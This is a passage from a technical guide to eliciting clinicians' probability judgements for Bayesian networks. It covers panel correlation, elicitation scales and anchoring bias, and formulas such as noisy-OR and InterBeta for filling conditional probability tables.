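The average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. It gives the following values:

| Experts asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
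|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.88 | 1.23 |
| no limit | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from five experts to sixteen more than triples the work, but the panel becomes equivalent to 1.88 independent experts instead of 1.67. No panel size can raise this above 2, because the variance of the average also equals *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n*. Adding experts shrinks the second term, which comes from their individual errors, but doesn't change the first, which comes from the error they share.

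A varied panel can therefore be worth more than a larger one. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.5 between clinicians at the same hospital and 0.2 between clinicians at different hospitals. Five clinicians at one hospital are then worth 1.67 independent experts. The panel in the register above, with three at one hospital and two at another, is worth 2.19, which is more than any number of clinicians from a single hospital. These correlations are invented, but the pattern fits a result by Hogarth. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes his finding that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate individual.

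In practice, *r* is hard to know. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, but these are correlations between their answers, not their errors. Two excellent clinicians would give similar answers because both are nearly right. Measuring the correlation between errors requires the true values, which a project usually lacks if it has to ask experts. A low correlation between answers isn't always a good sign, because in Broomell and Budescu's model careless, inconsistent judges also agree less.

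Any time left in the budget is probably better spent on another expert than on asking the same expert again in a different way. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods. However, the experts in that study estimated correlations, and the result may not hold for clinical probabilities.

### What this means for a panel of one or two

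Under this formula, for any correlation below 1, *n* experts achieve 1 − 1/*n* of the largest possible reduction in error variance. Two experts achieve half of that reduction, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. A project on a rare disease that can find only two suitable specialists still gains a good deal from asking the second.

The formula does not show that one or two experts are enough. It compares a panel with one typical expert, whose error may be very large. It also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and share no tendency to answer too high or too low. A lone expert may be much less accurate than colleagues would have been, and without other answers to compare, nobody can tell. Two experts' answers can reveal a disagreement, but not which expert is unusual. The formula also covers only the accuracy of the average, and a project may want more experts to find out how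 far clinicians disagree.

The formula also applies when experts answer separately and someone averages their answers afterwards. The paper on the oesophageal project reports a single set of answers for its two oncologists, who worked at the same institute, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much the second oncologist added.

### How long two projects took

Van der Gaag and colleagues give an unusually full account of the time the oesophageal network took. Drawing the graph took about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks. The team then spent over a year, on and off, unsuccessfully trying established ways of asking for probabilities. After it switched to written questions with a scale marked in words and numbers, getting the probabilities for the 40-node part of the network took about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks. The facilitators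 spent about ten hours preparing the questions for each interview. The oncologists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour.

That rate is 18 to 24 seconds per probability. The team in the earlier example, which needed nearly seven minutes per quantity, was asking for whole distributions. The oncologists gave single numbers and knew that rough ones would do, because the team working with them planned to identify the most influential probabilities and refine them later. They could also fill in the easier entries of a row first and divide the remaining probability among the others. Anyone who wants intervals or separate answers from each expert should budget much more time per probability.

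The two months also understate the time a new team would need. Van der Gaag and colleagues acknowledge that the oncologists had become more used to expressing their knowledge in numbers during the unsuccessful year, and so seemed less daunted. Part of that year in effect trained them, but the paper doesn't give the number of hours this took.

The COVID-19 project of Mascaro and colleagues was much larger, but it elicited the network's structure rather than its probabilities. In the workshops, experts discussed which variables to include and which ones affect which. The modellers then added what they called "indicative" parameters, based on the discussion, the literature and their own understanding, and used them to check that the network could reproduce typical cases. The probabilities for practical use were to come from patient databases.

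The 35 experts spent a combined 126 hours in online meetings. Seven workshops with 26 experts took 106 of these hours, and 15 follow-up meetings with 15 experts took the other 20. Some experts attended both. Each workshop lasted two hours, which the team considered the minimum for introducing the problem and the maximum most experts could spare. The total excludes the project staff's time and the time about 55 experts spent on the early surveys.

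| | Oesophageal network, graph | Oesophageal network, probabilities | COVID-19 networks, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| Meetings | about 35 to 50 | about 4 | 22 |
| Expert hours | about 140 to 210 | about 16 | 126 |
| Result | over 70 nodes | about 1,000 probabilities | two main published models |

The meeting counts and expert hours for the oesophageal network are estimates based on the reported schedule, assuming that both oncologists attended every interview and that there were no long breaks. They exclude the unsuccessful year. By these estimates, drawing the graph took far more of the experts' time than the final round of probabilities. The COVID-19 figure can't be used to estimate how much time filling in the tables takes. Experts were needed even when probabilities came from databases. Mascaro and colleagues later held 11 more meetings, which took 85 expert hours,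 mainly to fit one model to the available data.

### Keeping a log of hours and cost

Jiang and colleagues estimate that preparing an elicitation takes two weeks to four months and carrying it out takes two to six weeks. Preparation may include applying for ethics approval, which they advise doing before anyone contacts the experts. They also recommend paying experts, either a fixed fee or an hourly rate. Meeting in person adds travel and hotel costs, while answering by email is cheap but tends to engage experts less. Jiang and colleagues therefore prefer live video meetings, but Bojke and colleagues favour meeting face to face.

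These calendar estimates don't show how much work is involved, so a log should count hours per person. A two-hour interview with two experts and two facilitators takes four expert hours and four facilitator hours. For the invented example, with each clinician interviewed separately, the log might read:

| Activity | Sessions | Expert hours | Facilitator and staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and ethics approval | 0 | 0 | 20 |
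| Writing the questions | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Pilot of the first version, abandoned | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pilot of the revised version | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Training | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Individual interviews | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Group discussion | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Checking and entering the answers | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **9** | **24** | **94** |

At hypothetical rates of €100 an hour for experts and €50 for staff, the experts' time costs €2,400 and the staff's €4,700, for a total of €7,100. Unpaid expert hours still belong in the log, because another hospital may have to pay for them. The hours spent on the abandoned pilot belong there too, because a team that repeats the work from a record of only the successful sessions will set aside too little time. If the facilitator also takes a minute to note when each interview started and ended and which rows the clinician answered, a reader can check whether the last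 rows of a long table were rushed.

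## Asking for a single probability: words, numbers, frequencies and graphs

Once the clinicians have agreed to take part, the facilitator has to turn each table entry into a question. Take the probability of severe deterioration in the worst-case row of the invented example. Clinician A could get the question in any of these forms:

| Method | What clinician A sees | What clinician A does |
|---|---|---|
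| Bare line | "Probability of severe deterioration, given severe infection, high frailty and long delay", above a line marked 0, 50 and 100 | marks the line |
| Frequency | "Picture 100 adults with a severe infection, high frailty and a long delay. How many will deteriorate severely within 48 hours?" | gives a number out of 100 |
| Lottery | "Would you rather win a prize if such a patient deteriorates severely, or have a 30% chance of the same prize?" | chooses repeatedly, as the facilitator changes the 30% |
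| Scale with words and numbers | "A very frail adult comes in with a severe infection and waits a long time for treatment. How likely is severe deterioration within 48 hours?" | marks a line with words and percentages beside it |
| Adjustable bars | three bars on a screen, for none, moderate and severe | drags the bars until their lengths look right |

The Utrecht team tried the first three with its two oncologists, gave them up and designed the fourth.

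### Lines, frequencies and lotteries

A probability line takes almost no explaining, and it lets people think in proportions instead of exact figures. Van der Gaag and colleagues used a horizontal line and asked the oncologists to mark all the probabilities in a row on it. One row concerned a long tumour that encircled the oesophagus. It needed four marks, for patients who could swallow solid food, puréed food at best, only liquids, or nothing. The team wrote the requests in mathematical notation:

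Pr(Passage = liquid | Circumference = circular ∧ Shape = polypoid ∧ Length > 10 cm)

The oncologists had trouble telling what stood on which side of the vertical bar, which means "given". They also said that the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks attractively along it. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, notes that this spacing effect can't occur if every probability has its own line. The Dutch experience therefore doesn't show that a bare line fails when each question is in plain words and has its own line. People can still place their marks too close to the middle of a separate line, which Renooij calls the centering effect.

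One argument for asking for frequencies is that people register how often things happen with little effort. Renooij illustrates this with Linda, an invented former student activist. Many people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", although the combination cannot be more likely than "bank teller" alone. When asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description, most people correctly give the combination the smaller number. People who answer in frequencies are also more likely to notice when their answers add up to more than 100.

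The oncologists had to "imagine 100 patients" with a circular, polypoid tumour of more than 10 centimetres and say how many could swallow liquids at best. They found this close to impossible because the disease is so rare. A clinician who admits infected patients every day could probably picture 100 of them for the common rows of the invented table, but not for the rare ones.

In a lottery, the expert makes choices and the facilitator works out the probability from them. One version offers a choice between a sure sum of money and a gamble that pays $10,000 if an event happens and $1 if it doesn't. The facilitator varies the sure sum until the expert has no preference. If that happens at *x* dollars, the probability *p* of the event follows from

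*x* = 10,000*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*x* − 1) / 9,999

If an expert is indifferent at $3,000, the implied probability is 30%. But a more cautious expert with the same belief might accept a sure $2,000, and the formula would then give 20%.

The Utrecht team used a version that avoids this problem by offering the same prizes in two gambles. In the first, the expert wins a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour is longer than 10 centimetres and a chocolate bar if it isn't. In the second, the expert wins the holiday with a probability *p* that the facilitator varies. Let *q* be the expert's probability of a long tumour, and let *h* and *c* be the values the expert places on the holiday and the chocolate. Indifference means that

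*ph* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*c*

which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)(*h* − *c*) = 0. For anyone who prefers the holiday to the chocolate, *q* must equal *p*, whatever their attitude to risk.

The oncologists found many of the gambles hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. Renooij gives the example of winning a holiday if a patient dies. Gambles are also slow. If every choice halves the remaining range, five choices narrow it from 100 percentage points to about three, so each clinician would need 270 choices to fill in the 54 free entries of the invented example. The extra effort may not improve accuracy, as Renooij cites researchers who suspect that people overestimate the accuracy of gambles and underestimate that of quick scales.

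### How the Dutch group built its scale

Many people prefer words to numbers when they feel unsure, but a network needs numbers. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, asked three groups of medical professionals to give percentages for 12 expressions. The groups' median answers were almost the same. Seven of the expressions had the same order as in an earlier study, but different values. People seem to agree more on the order of such expressions than on their values.

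Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, therefore placed words on a scale without asking anyone to translate a word into a number. They ran four studies in Dutch:

1. They asked 53 students and staff to list the expressions they used for probability. The participants produced 144, of which seven were clearly the most common. Renooij and Witteman added "undecided" as a midpoint.
2. They had 95 students, about half of them medical, put the eight expressions in order. The medical students' order did not differ from the others'. When the expressions appeared inside sentences about illness, nearly half the students seemed to judge something else, such as whether the sentence was true.
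3. They had 84 students rate how different the expressions were, two at a time, and calculated positions that fitted these ratings, leaving out six students whose ratings fitted badly. They fixed "certain" at 100% and "impossible" at 0%.
4. They gave 123 students and staff six decisions to make, such as whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it. The risk appeared as a word in some cases and as a percentage in others.

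| Expression | Calculated in the third study | On the final scale |
|---|---|---|
| certain | 100% (fixed) | 100 |
| probable | 86% | 85 |
| possible | 86% | dropped |
| expected | 79% | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | not tested | 50 |
| undecided | 38% | dropped |
| uncertain | 25% | 25 |
| improbable | 16% | 15 |
| impossible | 0% (fixed) | 0 |

The final scale partly reflects Renooij and Witteman's own judgement. They dropped "possible" because it was so close to "probable", and "undecided" because people did not read it as a midpoint. They added "fifty-fifty" after the third study, although Van der Gaag and colleagues list it among the expressions that the first study produced. They also moved some values towards the middle, because students had rated pairs such as "certain" and "uncertain" as complete opposites, which pushed the words towards the ends of the scale.

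In the fourth study, people made much the same decisions with words as with percentages. The main exception was "uncertain". In one of the six situations, the ratio of yes to no answers differed by a factor of four between this word and 25%. This difference arose only when the expressions appeared in random order, whereas a printed scale always shows them in sequence.

The team drew the scale as a vertical line with numbers on the right and words on the left. They placed the words near the numbers but not level with them, to avoid suggesting that the two were exact equivalents. Each scale had a description of a patient beside it. One description began "Consider a patient with a polypoid oesophageal carcinoma" and gave the tumour's length as under 5 centimetres. The question was how likely it was that the tumour had grown into a particular layer of the oesophageal wall but no further. Each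 possible depth had its own question and scale. The team asked about one patient instead of 100 because some combinations of characteristics were very rare.

The questions for each row were on one page or on consecutive single-sided pages that the oncologists could spread out on the table, so they could compare the answers and check the total. They rarely needed further explanation. The descriptions reminded them of particular patients or published cases, which helped them to answer but could also bias their answers towards the most memorable cases.

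The two oncologists called the method much easier than any they had tried before. When they were unsure, they thought in words, and in the first interviews they often circled a word or made a mark near it. Later they marked the line and wrote a number beside the mark. According to van der Gaag and colleagues' 2001 report, this work took five two-hour interviews over fifteen months, not the two months given in 1999. The report also lists only eleven interviews of two to four hours for drawing the graph, so estimates for that stage based on the 1999 schedule are probably too high.

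### Trouble at the bottom of the scale

Oncologists rarely tell a patient that something is impossible. They say "improbable" instead, and the two experts took that word to mean 5% or less, although it was printed near 15% on the scale. Because they could see the numbers, they placed their marks lower. If the scale had shown only words and the team had converted "improbable" to 15%, those entries would have been at least three times what the experts meant. The experts also wanted an extra mark at 40%.

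Very small probabilities are harder to elicit. On a line 10 centimetres long, 0.1% and 1% are less than a millimetre apart, but the difference can matter a great deal. In the X-ray example, cutting the rate of positive results in patients without cancer from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance that a patient with a positive X-ray has no cancer from 13% to 1.5%.

The oncologists said they never felt the need for such extreme values. Yet the completed tables contained 312 zeros. The table for the cancer's stage could account for 120 of them, since each of its 24 rows has five zeros by definition. At least 192 were in other tables. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a mark at the bottom of the scale, beside "(almost) impossible", may rule out something the expert considered merely very rare.

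Renooij suggests using odds for rare events. A facilitator could follow up every mark near zero by asking whether the event can happen at all and, if so, whether its probability is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A logarithmic scale would also separate small values, but Renooij notes that people naturally think in equal steps.

### Testing the scale on students and physicians

The oncologists' approval is weak evidence, because they had already spent a year practising with other methods. Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, compared the scale with an otherwise identical one that had no words. They gave each of 107 arts or mathematics students one of the two scales and five minutes to estimate eight probabilities that had correct answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of 20 share a birthday.

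The words made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made students more certain of their answers, by about half a point on a five-point scale among arts students and a third of a point among mathematicians. Certainty was unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Witteman and Renooij count the extra certainty in the scale's favour, but it is also a drawback when the answers are no more accurate.

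In a later study, *Medicine in words and numbers*, Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) sent questionnaires to 300 randomly selected Dutch general practitioners, of whom 86 replied. Each questionnaire had 15 short case descriptions and used three scales in rotation, one with words, one with numbers and one with both. The physicians had to estimate a single probability in twelve of the cases, and the type of scale did not significantly change their estimates or their confidence in any of them.

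Of the 80 physicians who stated a preference, 34 chose numbers, 20 chose words and 26 chose both. These differences could easily be due to chance, but preference varied with experience. Half of the 22 physicians with 2 to 11 years in practice preferred words, compared with four of the 34 with 19 years or more. A scale with both words and numbers seems a sensible default for a mixed panel, mainly because it suits more people.

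The other three cases revealed a larger problem than the choice of scale. Some physicians gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "other". The rest saw "other" split into three more named diagnoses and a smaller "other". The probabilities of these four options should have added up to the probability of the original "other", but their total was higher in all three cases. In one case it averaged 123%, even without the first two diagnoses. The study recommends having people estimate a whole row together, making sure it adds up to exactly 100%, and avoiding vague options such as "other".

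Questions about the absence of something need care too. Celeux, Corset and colleagues built a network for a nuclear plant, but in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) they illustrate the difficulty with throat cancer. When asked for the probability of cancer in a non-smoker, most experts tend to repeat the probability for the whole population. That overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities for smokers and non-smokers, so if the probability for smokers is higher, the one for non-smokers must be lower. Putting the two questions side by side makes the mistake easier to spot.

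### Wheels, pie charts and bars

The oldest graphical tool is the probability wheel, a disc with a red part, a green part and a spinning pointer. The facilitator changes the size of the red part until the expert thinks the pointer is as likely to land there as the event is to happen. No prize is involved, so the expert's attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer. Renooij notes that experts may realise they are simply estimating how much of the disc is red.

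On a computer, the wheel becomes a pie chart with a slice for each state. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (Wang and Druzdzel, 2013; first presented in 2000) describes an adjustable pie chart and a bar graph for GeNIe, a program for building Bayesian networks. The expert drags the edge of a slice or the end of a bar, and the program adjusts the other states' probabilities in proportion to keep the total at 100%.

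Suppose clinician A has a row at 60% none, 30% moderate and 10% severe, and drags "severe" up to 20%. The other two bars now share 80% instead of 90%, so they shrink to 53.3% and 26.7%, numbers that clinician A never chose. If clinician A is sure of the 60%, locking that bar first means only "moderate" shrinks, to 20%.

Pie charts are good for judging a part against the whole, and bars are good for comparing parts. Wang and Druzdzel cite advice to use pie charts only when there are fewer than five slices. Experts have to type very small probabilities, because neither kind of chart can handle them.

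*A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities* (Wang, Dash and Druzdzel, 2001) compared the tools on people whose knowledge could be measured. Twenty-eight graduate students played a computer game for half an hour, moving a cat to catch a mouse. Whether the cat went left or right depended partly on chance and partly on the button pressed, the mouse's colour and position, and the cat's mood. That makes 32 combinations, and the program recorded the 400 to 800 moves that each student typically saw.

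The students then filled in the probability table for the cat's direction three times: once by typing numbers, once with an on-screen wheel and once with bars. The order of the methods varied between students. The researchers compared each answer with the frequencies that the student had actually seen, so a student who had happened to see unusual moves was not penalised.

Bars were more accurate than typing (*p* = 0.03) and faster (*p* = 0.007), where *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. The wheel was not significantly better than typing on either measure, and bars were not significantly more accurate than the wheel (*p* = 0.19). These were one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would raise the *p*-value for the accuracy of bars over typing to 0.06. Wang and Druzdzel, who apparently describe the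 same experiment, report that bars were 11% more accurate and 41% faster than typing. They call both graphical tools significantly better than typing, but the published tests support this only for bars.

Bars are therefore worth trying, especially for the time they save. It is less clear whether they are more accurate for clinicians, because the students were recalling moves from the previous half-hour and the cat could go in only two directions. The experiment also left out the scale with words and numbers, so it doesn't show whether a clinical project should choose that scale or bars. Other graphical tools capture a whole distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild found in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* that this approach could be highly accurate with laypeople.

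### How marks, examples and earlier answers pull an estimate

Physicians' probability estimates can shift a long way towards an irrelevant number. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) asked 191 physicians in Iowa to estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Physicians who had first seen a low number estimated 23%, and those who had first seen a high number estimated 53%. Making physicians accountable for their answers did not reduce the bias.

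The two groups chose similar treatments, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that anchoring may matter less for decisions than for estimates. It still matters to someone building a network, because the estimate itself goes into the table. Suppose a positive test multiplies the odds of an embolism by five. The network would then raise an estimate of 23% to 60%, and one of 53% to 85%.

*Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) reviews similar results in many kinds of judgement, including probabilities, and finds the effect even with clearly uninformative numbers. An anchor may not have to be a number. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied emergency patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. When the triage notes mentioned heart failure, physicians were a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, according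 to Medical Xpress (2023). Over the next 30 days, embolisms turned up equally often whether or not the notes had mentioned heart failure. A facilitator who introduces a question with a memorable case could similarly influence the answer.

The labels on a scale appear to have a weaker influence. Witteman and Renooij report that only 20% of the oncologists' answers fell exactly on a label. In a small test they mention, chess players estimated their chances of winning from a given position, and a line without labels produced the same estimates as lines with words or numbers. However, when 21 students answered the same questions two weeks apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.75. Witteman and Renooij think the students probably started from the same label both times, in which case the consistency is not evidence of accuracy. The starting position of adjustable bars may also influence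 answers, since three equal bars suggest 33% before the clinician has thought about the patient.

In a large table, the most likely anchor is the previous row. Suppose a clinician believes that 60% of the patients in some row won't deteriorate, but moves every answer a fifth of the way towards the last one. The answer will be 65% after a row at 85%, and 52% after a row at 20%. If half the panel works through the rows from the best case to the worst and the other half from the worst to the best, these errors partly cancel out, giving an average of 58.5% in this example. Comparing the two halves also gives a rough idea of how strong the effect is. The entries within a row should stay together so that clinicians can still check that they add up to 100%.

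Witteman and Renooij reversed the order of their questions for some students and found no effect, but the questions were largely unrelated. Neighbouring rows of a probability table describe nearly the same patient, so experts are more tempted to start from their previous answer.

Another expert's answer can also be an anchor. Celeux and colleagues interviewed their experts one at a time so that they wouldn't influence each other's answers. Clinicians who will later discuss their estimates can still write down a first answer alone. The two oncologists settled each answer together, so if one usually spoke first, that answer could have anchored the other's. Practice questions should come from another subject, so that their numbers don't resemble those in the table. Renooij also recommends telling experts about biases, but accountability did not help Brewer's physicians, so it would be unwise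 to rely on good intentions alone.

### What to record about the questions

Anyone who wants to repeat or criticise the elicitation needs to see what the clinicians saw. The record should include:

- **The exact wording of every question, in the original language.** Renooij and Witteman warn that their English words may not have the same connotations as the Dutch ones.
- **An image of the scale at its printed size, with the rule for reading marks.** Witteman and Renooij rounded marks to the nearest 5 and counted a circled "uncertain" as 30, because the word stood slightly above the 25. Another team might have entered 25.
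- **The order in which each clinician answered the rows**, along with the practice questions and any cases or numbers that the facilitator mentioned.
- **The software and its version**, including where the bars started, whether percentages were visible and which answers the clinician typed. The GeNIe version that Wang and Druzdzel describe gave the states of a new node equal probabilities and did not clearly show which numbers an expert had supplied, so a team using it would need its own list of completed rows.
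- **Each clinician's first answers**, kept separately from any that changed after discussion.

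## Filling a large table from a few elicited rows

The 54 free entries of the invented deterioration table are a lot to ask of one clinician. Several methods reduce the work. The clinician answers for a few anchor rows, or gives a few numbers about each parent, and a formula fills in the rest. Each formula depends on an assumption about how the parents act together. No expert looks at most of the numbers in the finished table unless the team arranges a review.

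### The oncologists' trends

Van der Gaag and colleagues describe a shortcut that the two oncologists in the Utrecht project came up with. The oncologists first filled in a row for the depth of invasion of a polypoid tumour shorter than 5 centimetres, with states from T1 (shallowest) to T4 (deepest). They then said that patients with an ulcerating tumour of the same length were 10% worse off. The team called such statements trends and encouraged the oncologists to give more.

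"10% worse off" can mean several things. After asking the oncologists, the team took it to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth would have been one level deeper if their tumour had been ulcerating. If the probabilities for the polypoid tumour are *x*₁ to *x*₄, those for the ulcerating tumour are:

*y*₁ = *x*₁ − 0.10*x*₁
*y*₂ = *x*₂ − 0.10*x*₂ + 0.10*x*₁
*y*₃ = *x*₃ − 0.10*x*₃ + 0.10*x*₂
*y*₄ = *x*₄ + 0.10*x*₃

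For example, the trend turns an invented row of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% into 18%, 29%, 39% and 14%. The new row always adds up to 100%, because every patient who leaves one depth moves to the next.

A trend replaces a whole row with one number, and it suits the way clinicians compare patients. But any mistake in the first row carries over to every row derived from it. If the oncologists had put T1 at zero for polypoid tumours, it would also be zero for ulcerating ones. The arithmetic also moves the same share of patients at every depth, which the oncologists may not have intended.

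### Noisy-OR for separate causes

Noisy-OR suits an effect that is either present or absent and has several causes, each able to produce it alone. Cause *i* produces the effect with probability *p*ᵢ. A leak, λ, covers all the causes that are not in the network. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and the leak fails too. If these failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

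P(effect) = 1 − (1 − λ) × ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The product covers only the causes that are present. With a leak of 0.05 and two causes of 0.4 and 0.3, the probability of the effect when both are present is

1 − 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1 − 0.399 = 0.60

The saving grows quickly with the number of causes. For ten causes, 11 numbers fill a table of 1,024 rows.

The modeller can easily ask the wrong question, though. The 0.4 is the probability that the first cause produces the effect by itself. Among patients who have only that cause, the effect is slightly more common, at 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.43, because the leak can also produce it. The lecture slides *Canonical Models* accordingly list two parametrisations of the leaky noisy-OR, and each needs its own question. Clinicians know about patients, so they will probably give 0.43 for the first cause and 0.335 for the second. If the modeller enters these answers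 as *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula counts the leak three times and gives 0.64 instead of 0.60. The modeller can convert an answer *q* about patients with *p* = (*q* − λ) / (1 − λ).

Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, note that noisy-OR and its relatives usually need a state in which the cause is absent. That rules them out for the invented table, where even the mildest state is an infection. Díez and Druzdzel (2006), in *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering*, review the wider family, which includes noisy-MAX for nodes with more than two states. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables well in two of three networks. They also cite a network for detecting classical swine fever, in which a leaky noisy-OR version needed 348 parameters instead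 of 470, a saving of only 26%.

Noisy-OR can fail completely when drugs interact. Suppose the effect is an abnormal potassium level, and the causes are two diuretics, one that lowers potassium and one that raises it. Either drug alone can push the level out of range, but together they may balance each other. Noisy-OR can't represent this, since adding a cause never lowers its result. It gives 0.60 for the two drugs together when the true probability may be below 0.3. Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker, in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*, report that careless use of noisy-OR can substantially worsen a network's performance, especially where causes cancel each other. They designed an alternative formula for such cases and applied it in pharmacology.

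Noisy-OR can also underestimate the combined risk. If each of two drugs causes bleeding in 5% of patients and the leak is zero, noisy-OR gives just under 10% for the combination, even if the drugs together cause bleeding in 30%. A quick test is to ask the clinicians directly for the probability in a patient with both causes. If their answer is far from the calculated one, the table needs another method.

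### InterBeta, step by step

For a child whose states have a natural order, such as none, moderate and severe, the modeller can elicit the two extreme rows and calculate the rest as intermediate cases. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes and tests one such method, InterBeta. It uses the Beta distribution, which spreads probability between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine the distribution's shape, and its mean is α / (α + β).

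For the invented table, the work goes as follows:

1. The facilitator asks clinician D for the lowest-risk row (mild infection, low frailty, short delay) and the highest-risk row (severe infection, high frailty, long delay).
2. The modeller divides the line into thirds, one for each state of the child, and finds a Beta curve that fits each answer. Clinician D's lowest-risk row fits Beta(1,5), and the highest-risk row is its mirror image, Beta(5,1).
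3. Each parent's states get the values 0, ½ and 1, from lowest to highest risk. The average of the three values is the row's weight, *W*.
4. Every other row gets a curve between the two extremes, with α = 5*W* + 1(1 − *W*) and β = 1*W* + 5(1 − *W*).
5. The share of the curve in each third of the line is the probability of that state.

| Row | *W* | Curve | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
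| lowest risk | 0 | Beta(1,5) | 0.868 | 0.128 | 0.004 |
| halfway | 0.5 | Beta(3,3) | 0.210 | 0.580 | 0.210 |
| highest risk | 1 | Beta(5,1) | 0.004 | 0.128 | 0.868 |

The halfway row is for a patient with a moderate infection, medium frailty and a medium delay. But a patient with a severe infection, medium frailty and a short delay gets the same row, because (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 is also 0.5. Seven of the 27 combinations share this row, and the table has only seven different rows. Few clinicians would accept that a severe infection treated quickly carries the same risk as a moderate one treated after a medium delay.

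Parent weights help with this. Barons and colleagues suggest asking which factor matters most, and then how important each of the others is as a percentage of it. Suppose clinician D chooses infection severity and says that frailty and delay are each 50% as important. Dividing 1, 0.5 and 0.5 by their total gives normalised weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For the severe infection with medium frailty and a short delay,

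*W* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

The curve becomes Beta(3.5, 2.5). Its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.58, and the probability of severe deterioration rises from 21% to 36%. Two short answers about importance caused this large change in a row that clinician D never saw.

Some versions of InterBeta calculate *W* as a geometric mean, which multiplies the three values and takes the cube root. Blomaard and colleagues point out that a single zero then makes the whole weight zero. In the invented table, 19 of the 27 rows would be identical to the lowest-risk row, including the row for a very frail patient with a severe infection who was treated quickly. The ordinary average and a modified geometric mean that Blomaard and colleagues tested both avoid this, but the ordinary average fitted as well or better in most of their simulations.

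### One peak or two

InterBeta averages the parameters of the two curves. Averaging the two elicited rows themselves gives a very different halfway row of 43.6% none, 12.8% moderate and 43.6% severe. Barons and colleagues warn that mixing the rows distorts the shape of the distribution in the middle of a table.

An older method, the weighted sum algorithm, mixes rows. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das illustrates it with the efficiency of a small company whose staff have very high morale, very little training and very poor managers. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the algorithm gives the company a 40% chance of very low efficiency, a 40% chance of very high efficiency and only a 3% chance of average efficiency. Das considers this reasonable because the combination of conditions is confusing.

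A row with two peaks may be right if, for example, patients with a certain infection either respond to the first antibiotic or collapse, with few in between. One peak makes more sense if their responses vary gradually. The formula determines the number of peaks without clinical input, so it is worth showing the clinicians the halfway row before calculating the others.

A clear advantage of Das's method over asking for fixed extremes is that experts don't have to imagine very rare kinds of patients. For each state of each parent, the expert decides which states of the other parents usually go with it, then gives a row for that combination. With three parents of five states each, this takes at most 15 rows instead of the full table's 125.

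Fitting a curve can also change the rows that the expert did answer. Barons and colleagues give the example of a four-state row of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, which their software can only approximate. A Beta curve cannot reproduce an exact zero, because it puts some probability in every section of the line. That protects the network against careless zeros, but a state that really is impossible will need to be set to zero by hand.

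### Ranked nodes and functional interpolation

*Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, introduces the ranked nodes method, which also places ordered states along a line from 0 to 1. The modeller combines the parents' positions into one centre and puts a normal distribution around it, cut off at 0 and 1. The area under the curve over each state's section of the line gives the probability of that state.

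In a simplified version of the invented example, each parent is fixed at the midpoint of its third. This puts severe infection at 5/6, medium frailty at 1/2 and short delay at 1/6, so with equal weights the normal distribution is centred on 1/2. A variance of 0.04 gives a row of about 20%, 60% and 20%, close to InterBeta's, while a variance of 0.01 gives 5%, 90% and 5%. The full method lets each parent vary within its third.

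The modeller can replace the average with a weighted maximum, which moves the centre towards the parent with the highest value, or a weighted minimum, which moves it towards the lowest. A weighted maximum might suit a condition that one bad risk factor is nearly enough to cause.

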